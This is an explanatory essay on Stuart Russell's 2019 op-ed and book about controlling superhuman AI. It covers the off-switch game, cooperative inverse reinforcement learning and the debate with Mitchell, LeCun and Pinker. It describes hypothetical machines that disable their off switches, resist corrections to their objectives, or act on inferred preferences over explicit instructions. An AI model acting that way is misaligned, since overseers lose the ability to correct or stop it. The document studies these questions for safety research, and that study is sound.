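# Stuart Russell's 2019 New York Times op-ed "How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us"

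## What did Russell argue, and where did the argument come from?

"How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us" is an opinion article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published in The New York Times in October 2019. Russell warned that humans could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) built on the field's current principles once it became more capable than people, and he proposed building it on different principles. His book *Human Compatible*, published on 8 October 2019, makes the case at length. Melanie Mitchell challenged both the article and the book in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), a reply that the newspaper published on 31 October.

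Russell is an AI researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded and directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's best-selling textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded, but reached no firm conclusion. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell said that in about 2013 he came to believe the field had been thinking about AI in entirely the wrong way.

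Russell argued that a machine with a fixed objective becomes unsafe as it becomes more capable. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, because that uncertainty would give them a reason to let a human approve, correct or stop what they do. Someone can agree with him about the problem and still doubt his proposal, so each needs its own support.

### The standard model

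In AI research, an objective is the quantity a machine is built to maximise, also called a reward function or a utility function. Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People specify an objective, and the machine optimises it. A route planner looks for the shortest path to a destination. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Other fields also optimise a specified objective. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit.

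The standard model assumes that a machine is intelligent "to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve ...", as Russell puts it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. AI researchers adapted this definition from an old account of human rationality, which Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) was a mistake. The definition suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own ends, but a machine has no ends until somebody writes them down. It can satisfy the definition perfectly while doing great harm if the written objectives leave that harm out.

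### Why a wrong objective matters more in a capable machine

Russell's usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. In a modern version from the op-ed, quoted by Mitchell, Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". People caused the rise in carbon dioxide, and the system's objective does not include keeping them alive.

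Russell thinks that writing better instructions fails for any task in the open world, because a request states only a small part of what a person wants. In the Future of Life Institute interview he gives the example of someone who asks for coffee. The person does not want coffee at all costs, but doesn't say that the helper should not kill anyone, empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. Another human fills in these conditions without effort. A standard-model machine has only the objective, so its designers would have to list every condition in advance. Even with unlimited patience they could not do this, because people do not fully know their own preferences. Russell's example is the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He has never tried one, so he cannot say whether he would want it.

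Mistakes of this kind are easy to fix while machines are weak, because the designer can see the bad result, reset the machine and try another objective. Russell argues that once the machine can plan better than its designer, the situation is like playing chess against a much stronger player whose aims conflict with ours. He concludes in the op-ed, again as Mitchell quotes it, that if the machine "is more intelligent than us, we lose". He wrote in the book that such machines were quite unlikely to arrive within the next few years and would need several conceptual breakthroughs first.

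This argument assumes that people could not simply turn the machine off. Russell defends that assumption with his best-known line, that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver coffee, and it would succeed with probability *p* if nobody interfered. If there is a chance *q* that someone switches it off on the way, its chance of success drops to *p*(1 − *q*). Disabling the switch raises that chance by *pq*, which is positive whenever there is any chance of interference. A robot that ranks its plans only by their chance of delivering coffee will therefore disable the switch, unless doing so would reduce that chance by more than *pq* in some other way.

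The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a machine can reach it more easily if it stays on or has more money or computing power. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of machines with very different goals to end up with the same subgoals. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, had said that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article adapted from the book, Russell replied that no instinct is necessary, because self-preservation follows from whatever objective the engineers do build in.

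The same article responds to an objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agreed that it might well understand this, but understanding a harm does not give the machine a reason to avoid it if the harm has no weight in its objective.

This reasoning is sound only if the machine plans over consequences that include its own shutdown and can do something about the switch. A Go program has a fixed objective but poses no such danger, because it represents only the board. The diagnosis applies to systems that combine a fixed objective with a broad model of the world and the means to act in it. It does not establish how closely a given real system fits that description.

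### The remedy and its three principles

Someone who accepts the diagnosis could respond by not building such machines at all. Russell considered this but thought it would be very hard to bring about because the potential economic gain is so large. In *If We Succeed* he estimates that bringing everyone on Earth up to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States would raise world output almost tenfold, a gain worth about $13.5 quadrillion today at a 5 per cent discount rate. He therefore preferred to change what researchers try to build.

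Russell defines machines as beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, instead of *their* objectives, as in the old definition. Because our objectives are in us, the machine has to work with incomplete information about them. Russell spells this out in three principles meant to guide the people who design machines, not to be programmed in as rules.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, however far into the future, including what that person could not put into words. The machine has no separate interest in its own survival.
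2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are. It spreads its belief over many possibilities, and in Russell's version it gives at least some small probability to every preference a human could logically have.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Behaviour includes choices, commands and requests, but also inaction, and Russell extends it to the artefacts and social structures that people have made.

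Under these principles, a machine treats a request as evidence about a much larger set of preferences rather than as its whole purpose. Russell describes a robot sent for coffee that finds none at a petrol station 250 miles from the nearest town. A robot built on the standard model sets off across the desert, while one built on the new model offers tea, because a person who asks for coffee probably expected to find some nearby at a reasonable price.

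A person reaching for the off switch also gives the machine evidence about what that person wants. The machine is probably doing something the person does not want, so stopping serves its only objective. Russell and his colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, the assistance game, in which human and machine share a payoff that only the human knows.

Russell's proposal requires machines to keep learning about human preferences as they work, as well as to be uncertain about them. He concedes that a machine that can learn nothing more may as well pursue an average of the possible preferences, which returns it to the old model of a fixed objective. His remedy therefore assumes more than his diagnosis does, because it needs machines to go on learning from people's behaviour, and to read it correctly, for as long as people need them to defer.

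### Where the ideas came from

Russell acknowledges that much of his diagnosis is old. He traces the standard model back to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added probability, proposing that people act to maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms. AI researchers adopted the theory in the following decade.

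The worry about losing control of AI is about as old as AI. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then we would, as a species, feel greatly humbled. He did not explain why turning off the power might fail. In a lecture to a learned society in Manchester that year, he went further and said that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control.

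Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came closest to Russell's formulation. He had watched a program by Arthur Samuel learn to play draughts far better than Samuel could, and in 1960 he warned about machines whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with. He wrote that we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...". Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* also credits Wiener with observing that badly defined purposes were a minor risk as long as machines were stupid and people could reset them.

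Russell takes the orthogonality thesis from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The thesis implies that we cannot count on a machine to arrive at good goals on its own just because it is intelligent enough. Bostrom's book also made much of the case that adding extra clauses to an objective fails. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recalls a large part of the book as a series of such examples.

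Russell's main addition was the remedy, which grew out of his own technical work. He published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998 and another with Andrew Ng in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and learns how to behave, whereas IRL starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. IRL was an early form of the third principle. The second principle addresses an omission that Russell finds puzzling. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that their systems would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but still assumed that the objective was perfectly known.

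### The social media example

The climate machine is imaginary, but Russell also gave a present-day example, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He called their effects a foretaste of what a wrong objective can do. Designers typically set these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell claims that the algorithms achieve this better by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict than by showing them what they like. Since people with extreme political views are more predictable, he argues, the algorithms push users towards the extremes. In the book, he lists consequences that include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

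This account depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The algorithm has to optimise clicks over a long period, because changing the user doesn't help a system that only predicts the next click. Extreme users have to be more predictable than moderate ones; Russell offers the intuition that it is hard to imagine what articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. The material on screen also has to shift people's preferences enough to have a visible effect on politics.

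Russell's confidence also varies. He states the effect as fact in the book. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says the algorithms "seem to have figured out" how to do it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, though he still states flatly that the algorithms will learn to manipulate people.

The essay cites one source for the mechanism, an August 2019 Wired article that Russell wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), the three blame reinforcement learning in news feeds, together with bots that amplify targeted messages, for a rise in political radicalism. They call for a regulator that would run digital clinical trials on such algorithms before companies release them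 to billions of people, which suggests that little had been measured. Because the article is a policy argument that Russell co-wrote, it is weak support for a factual claim he also makes elsewhere.

Slate Star Codex raised doubts early, in an otherwise warm review of the book. It cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and work suggesting that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and might even do the reverse. This evidence was also thin. The review conceded that correlational studies are a poor guide, and that YouTube's earlier algorithms, which the studies had not covered, might have been worse.

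Russell's claim is causal, so the way to test it is to randomly assign users to different ranking rules and compare their views some months later. Researchers have published such experiments on live platforms since 2023, and any current verdict has to rest on their results. The support Russell cited makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish it.

Russell's off-switch argument does not depend on what Facebook did to its users, so his diagnosis can survive without this example. But the example raises a difficulty for his remedy. A machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences could also succeed by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, much as Russell says the click-maximising algorithm does. He recognises the problem in *If We Succeed*, where he says his model leaves open how to handle preferences that change.

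## How would uncertainty make a machine defer to people?

Russell's mathematical model, the assistance game, assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed while the machine learns about them. He developed the model at Berkeley with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines it under its original name, CIRL.

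### The assistance game

CIRL gives the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward. If the robot sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns that coffee is part of that reward, so it values the person having coffee. With the more obvious use of inverse reinforcement learning, the robot would infer the person's reward function and adopt it as its own. It would then want coffee for itself, which wouldn't help anyone.

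Plain IRL has a less obvious flaw too. It assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if the robot were not there. But someone who wants the robot to make the coffee tomorrow has good reason to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The robot, for its part, should ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under supervision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made both of them players in a game with these parts:

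- a set of states, *S*, which are the situations the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a reward function, *R*, which pays both players the same amount and depends on the state, on both actions and on a parameter θ that encodes the human's preferences;
- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
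- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and collect the same reward. The robot can then revise its belief about θ based on what the human did.

Russell's three principles correspond directly to parts of this definition. The robot's only reward is the one it shares with the human, it starts with a prior over θ rather than knowing θ, and it learns about θ from the human's actions.

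Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the human knows θ only in the sense of acting as if she did. She can therefore know θ even though, in his view, people cannot write their preferences down, just as English speakers can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to state the acoustic rule.

He also uses the model to explain what is wrong with having a person hand out rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If a robot's objective is the reward signal, it can do very well by forcing the person to always send the highest signal. In an assistance game, the signal is only evidence about θ, and the payoff depends on θ itself, so a robot that tampers with the signal loses information. Russell adds that the robot gains nothing by changing the person's preferences if it has to maximise the original ones. However, this rules out manipulation by assumption.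 Real preferences also change for good reasons, and a robot bound to the original ones would ignore those changes.

Because the players share a payoff, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, even though neither is an explicit objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved two main results about how the human should teach and how the robot should learn.

In a CIRL game, the robot can play optimally if it keeps track of the current state and its current belief about θ. It can forget how it arrived at that belief. Problems in which two cooperating agents each hold private information are generally extremely hard to compute, but the only private information in a CIRL game is θ, so the researchers could reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. Their proof treats the two players as if they could agree on their strategies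 before the human sees θ, which the researchers concede is infeasible in reality. Even the reduced problem can be very demanding, although Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

The other result is that acting as a lone expert is generally not the best way to teach the robot. The researchers proved this with a small example about office supplies.

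### Paperclips and staples

A human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It initially treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Russell works through the case θ = 0.49, in which the human very slightly prefers staples to paperclips, in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), a set of lecture slides. Her options have the following results.

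| Human makes | Worth now | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02, the most she can get on her own turn. The robot learns only that θ is below 0.5. It can learn nothing more before it acts, so it does best to treat θ as the average of the values still possible, which is 0.25. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples, which are actually worth 45.9.

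If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn. A robot that assumes she is an expert infers that she values the two items equally, so it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. Her small sacrifice gains her about 4.1.

The sacrifice raises the total over a range of preferences. If she makes staples and the robot follows, the total is 92(1 − θ), while making one of each always leads to a total of 51. One of each is better for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a lone expert would choose it only at exactly 0.5. Outside that range she should make what she prefers. The example proves that an expert demonstration can teach the wrong lesson, but the average gain from teaching is small. θ falls inside the range only about one time in nine, and averaged over every possible θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3.

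Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tried teaching in a larger setting, where a simulated robot moved around a grid with some areas worth more than others. For the first half of each run, the "human" steered while the robot observed. The researchers then put the robot at a random spot and left it to collect reward on its own. They sampled 500 sets of reward parameters and described the grid with either 3 or 10 features. For each set, they compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one.

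In the paper's illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive path visited both areas of high reward. Across the experiment, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations, and the reward function it inferred was closer to the true one. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be good at the task but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, many different preferences would lead to the same path, and the human has no way to signal which one is hers.

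The simulation involved no human subjects. An algorithm chose the instructive path to suit the method the robot would use to interpret it. The simulation therefore supports the claim that good teaching would help, but it can't show that people teach this way or that a robot should count on them to do so.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied that question with data from an earlier experiment on 60 people recruited online. The participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some participants were only trying to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. Milli and Dragan gave the recorded moves to two kinds of robot, one that assumed the person was only trying to score and one that assumed the person was teaching.

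The robot that assumed teaching did clearly worse than the literal robot when people were just trying to score, and no better when they were trying to teach. The second result is probably because people varied in how much they adapted their behaviour for the learner. Milli and Dragan also proved that in any game with a shared payoff, taking a teacher literally is at least as good as mistaking an ordinary performer for a teacher. So the safer design may be a simple robot that people can learn to teach. The paperclips example fits this, because the human's sacrifice improves the outcome even when the robot takes her for an expert.

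### The off-switch game

The same four researchers used a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let someone turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, at least well enough to act on it, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

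- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. The outcome is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce what it wants to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a value of *U*, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human lets an action of value *U* go ahead, and let E stand for the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot's incentive to wait is

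Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

The first term is the robot's expected payoff from waiting. The second is the payoff from the better alternative, either acting at once (worth E[*U*]) or shutting down (worth 0). If Δ is positive, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone and letting the human decide.

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting then yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. For any *U*, this is at least as good as either acting or shutting down, so it is also at least as good on average, and Δ cannot be negative. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

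*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the example from Russell's book. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she declines, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because her veto prevents the 40 per cent chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

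The assistant should ask even when it is fairly sure of the answer. In a variation, Neth lets the value range from −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90 per cent confident that its owner wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive to ask shrinks from 8 to 0.5. The game assigns no penalty for asking. If interrupting the owner made her even 1 unit worse off, this assistant would do better to book without asking.

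The argument works only if the human's decision depends on *U*. Suppose that lightning, not a person, might cut the robot's power, with the same probability however good or bad the action is. The robot would learn nothing by waiting for the lightning, and would lose some of the value of a good action. But when a rational human reaches for the switch, the robot learns that *U* is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent's decision worse on average.

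"The Off-Switch Game" also contrasts its approach with a 2015 proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues to modify a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. That method could at best leave the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, uncertainty gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to press it itself.

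A robot that waits also benefits the human. If she is rational, she can accept its good actions and refuse bad ones, so she is never worse off than she would be without it. This is what Russell means by a "provably beneficial" machine.

### A certain robot and a mistaken human

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 30, and the human would approve it 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 27, so the robot prefers to act. The same holds for any value it is certain of, because the human can tell it nothing new and can only make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty does as well by waiting as by acting only if the human never errs. Even then it is indifferent between the two, so it has no reason to protect the switch.

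A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should have little doubt about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

Most people are somewhere between a toddler and a perfectly rational agent. The researchers model them as noisily rational, which means that they make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The probability of approval is

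π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 10, she would wrongly approve an action worth −5 about 38 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2 per cent of the time. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows very large she might as well toss a coin.

If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait becomes

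Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

π′(*U*) is how fast the probability of approval rises as the action gets better, so the first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices depend closely on what is good for her. *C* is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is the value that would be lost if those interventions were random, like the lightning. The robot waits when the first term is larger. In the toddler's case, σ² is small, π′ is close to 0 and μ is large, so the car drives on.

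The hotel example illustrates how much error the result can tolerate. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. The value of asking then falls from 18 to 18 − 26ε, which stays above the 10 from booking at once as long as she is wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time. But for the more confident assistant, Neth finds that an error rate just above 1 per cent is enough to make it book without asking.

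Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues object in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the bell curve and the formula for human error are unrealistic. Their criticism applies to the case where the human sometimes makes mistakes. The theorem about a rational human relies on neither assumption, but it requires that the human never make a mistake, which is a larger idealisation.

A robot also has to allow for mistakes when it learns from behaviour. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* that when someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. It could then become confident in that false conclusion, which would weaken its reason to defer. A robot with a good model of human error avoids this mistake, but it can also recognise when a person's instruction is probably wrong. Later work by Smitha Milli with Hadfield-Menell,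 Dragan and Russell, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her inferred preferences than by obeying her literally.

### How uncertain should the robot be?

Designers who want a robot to defer cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knew nothing about a person's preferences would not know which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this trade-off between deference and usefulness with a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer and chooses how much weight the robot gives to the customer's rough indication of what she wants. The robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. More uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less helpful, and its helpfulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to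 choose from. The researchers expect deference to become harder to secure as an AI system's decisions grow more complex.

Russell thinks an uncertain machine can still get a lot done. In his 2019 slides, he says that a robot asked for coffee learns that the person values coffee more than the robot had assumed, other things being equal. The robot does not need to know how much the person values everything else in the house if it leaves those things as they were. This is usually safe, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to suit themselves.

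Russell applies the same idea to image recognition. A conventional classifier typically treats all errors as equally serious, so it does nothing extra to avoid labelling a person as a gorilla. A classifier that was uncertain about how serious its errors were could label the safe cases, return "don't know" for the others and prompt people for guidance.

The off-switch game is a limited model of a machine that operates over time, because it has a single round and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes a mild version in which the robot disables the switch, does nothing risky and watches the human until it understands why she wanted to turn it off. He does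 not think this is obviously bad, provided that the robot ends up with the right idea of what she wants. But if it becomes confident in the wrong idea, she can no longer switch it off.

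## How did other researchers and reviewers respond?

The most direct reply to the op-ed came from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute. Her main objection was that a machine like the one Russell described probably could not exist. She doubted that his climate control system could have enough general ability to defeat humanity yet lack the common sense to know that killing everyone is a bad way to reduce carbon dioxide.

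In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which reasoning is hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. A machine with general intelligence would therefore also have common sense, values and social judgement, which would temper how it pursued its goals. It would develop those goals as people do, by being part of a human society and culture, rather than having engineers simply "insert" them.

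Mitchell also questioned whether a machine could have the flexibility of a human mind and keep the speed and precision of a computer. She borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". He reasoned that people cannot directly use their neurons' elaborate calculations to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to its circuits. Mitchell suspected, though she admitted she could not prove it, that the biases and emotions that look like flaws in human thinking are part of what makes it general.

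Russell replied to Rodney Brooks that a machine can understand a harm without having any reason to avoid it, and this reply applies to Mitchell's argument too. A con artist understands what his victims want and uses this against them. Common sense would keep the climate machine from misreading its instructions, but Russell's machine can do harm without misreading anything. Mitchell's argument removes the danger only if understanding human values always brings some commitment to them. The human case doesn't support that, because people who grew up in human societies still do one another great harm.

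Her doubt about inserting goals is harder to answer, and it challenges both Russell's diagnosis and his remedy. His first principle requires designers to give a machine the objective of satisfying human preferences. If machines can only acquire goals through something like an upbringing, designers cannot insert that objective either. They would then have less control over a machine's goals, which is a reason for concern.

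### Mitchell's forecast seven years later

Mitchell wrote in 2019 that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she partly blamed a poor understanding of intelligence for the field's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment. In a recorded debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell said he was reasonably confident that superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century. He added that most experts expected it sooner.

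Some forecasters now expect superhuman AI very soon. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly meaning the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Shortly before, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

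Other observers are less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large experiments, but doesn't think this will make them dramatically different in nature. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that many companies still need their software engineers even though AI now writes nearly all the code. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task.

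These are forecasts, so they cannot refute Mitchell's, but her forecast of "centuries" now looks very hard to defend. She described the best machines of 2019 as far below humans in all but narrow domains such as chess and Go, and that description is plainly out of date. Even Lambert and Narayanan are arguing about what follows when machines do much of the work of experts.

Mitchell remains sceptical about how AI systems think. In a March 2026 interview with Benjamin Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said she was surprised by how fast AI had taken off. She did not think that language models yet had the internal models of the world they would need to understand it and deal with novelty. She also objected to describing AI systems as devious or scheming. In August, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she called AI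 a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack adequate methods to measure.

This view fits awkwardly with her reply to Russell. In 2019 she thought general intelligence probably could not exist without humanlike values and limitations. If an alien kind of intelligence can do much of what experts do, a system can be more capable without humanlike values than she supposed. She could answer that these systems still lack general intelligence, but a machine may not need general intelligence to be dangerous.

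### The argument on Facebook

Russell was already arguing with other AI researchers when the op-ed appeared. On 26 September 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans acquired that drive through evolution, and AI did not evolve. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Ben Pace later reproduced the resulting discussion in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

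Russell answered with a harsher version of his coffee argument, in which the agent also has a button that switches off the human who might interfere. The agent's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference.

Zador's best point was that this result depends on the world Russell chose for the agent. In the real world, people retaliate and might build other robots to protect themselves, so attacking them is seldom a good way to get coffee. He compared the plan to kill people to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is valid but unnatural. He added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he had claimed the result only for the model he defined, and that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

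LeCun argued that designers would build in safeguards, just as carmakers fit brakes, and would update a machine's objective whenever it caused unforeseen harm. He said that societies already use laws to do this for people and companies, and that machines should be easier to manage because engineers can change their objectives directly. As an example of such a correction, he said that Facebook had stopped maximising click-through several years earlier. Russell said this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

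The Facebook example supports both LeCun and Russell. Facebook chose a bad objective, but it could replace it because its algorithm could not prevent the change. A more capable machine with a fixed objective would have the same reason to resist a new objective as to resist being switched off. LeCun's safeguard therefore works only if the machine accepts corrections, which Russell was trying to ensure. LeCun also observed that the AI systems of 2019 were not autonomous. Engineers trained them in advance, and they then carried out their tasks without further reference to the objective. This was a fair description of AI systems at the time, but Russell was warning about future ones.

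Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to find common ground. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1 per cent risk to humanity's existence. When LeCun proposed that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, Bengio answered that systems trained to make such judgments tend to be biased. He also worried that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems become more powerful, their mistakes will do more harm and leave people less time to react.

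Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who was then trying to prove when instrumental convergence occurs, later criticised the debate as confused. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that the machine learns to seek it, given an environment and some beliefs about what the machine's objective might be. Russell's model proves that seeking power can be the best plan, but not how often it is. Zador asserted that killing people would almost never be the best plan, but gave no calculation. Turner also doubted that the debate had changed many minds.

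### Russell's replies to Pinker and other sceptics

In a Future of Life Institute debate with Russell, the psychologist Steven Pinker called Russell's examples self-refuting because they assume that engineers would give a supposedly intelligent system a single goal and control of the planet without testing it first. He noted that even a car, which is built to go fast, also has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. In his view, a system that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent, and nobody would put it in charge of anything.

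Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine with a thousand goals still has to weigh them against each other, so in effect it has a single ranking of possible futures, which will leave something out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser will typically push whatever its objective omits to an extreme if that helps at all with the listed goals. This is a better argument than the cancer and paperclip stories because it doesn't depend on anyone making a foolish request.

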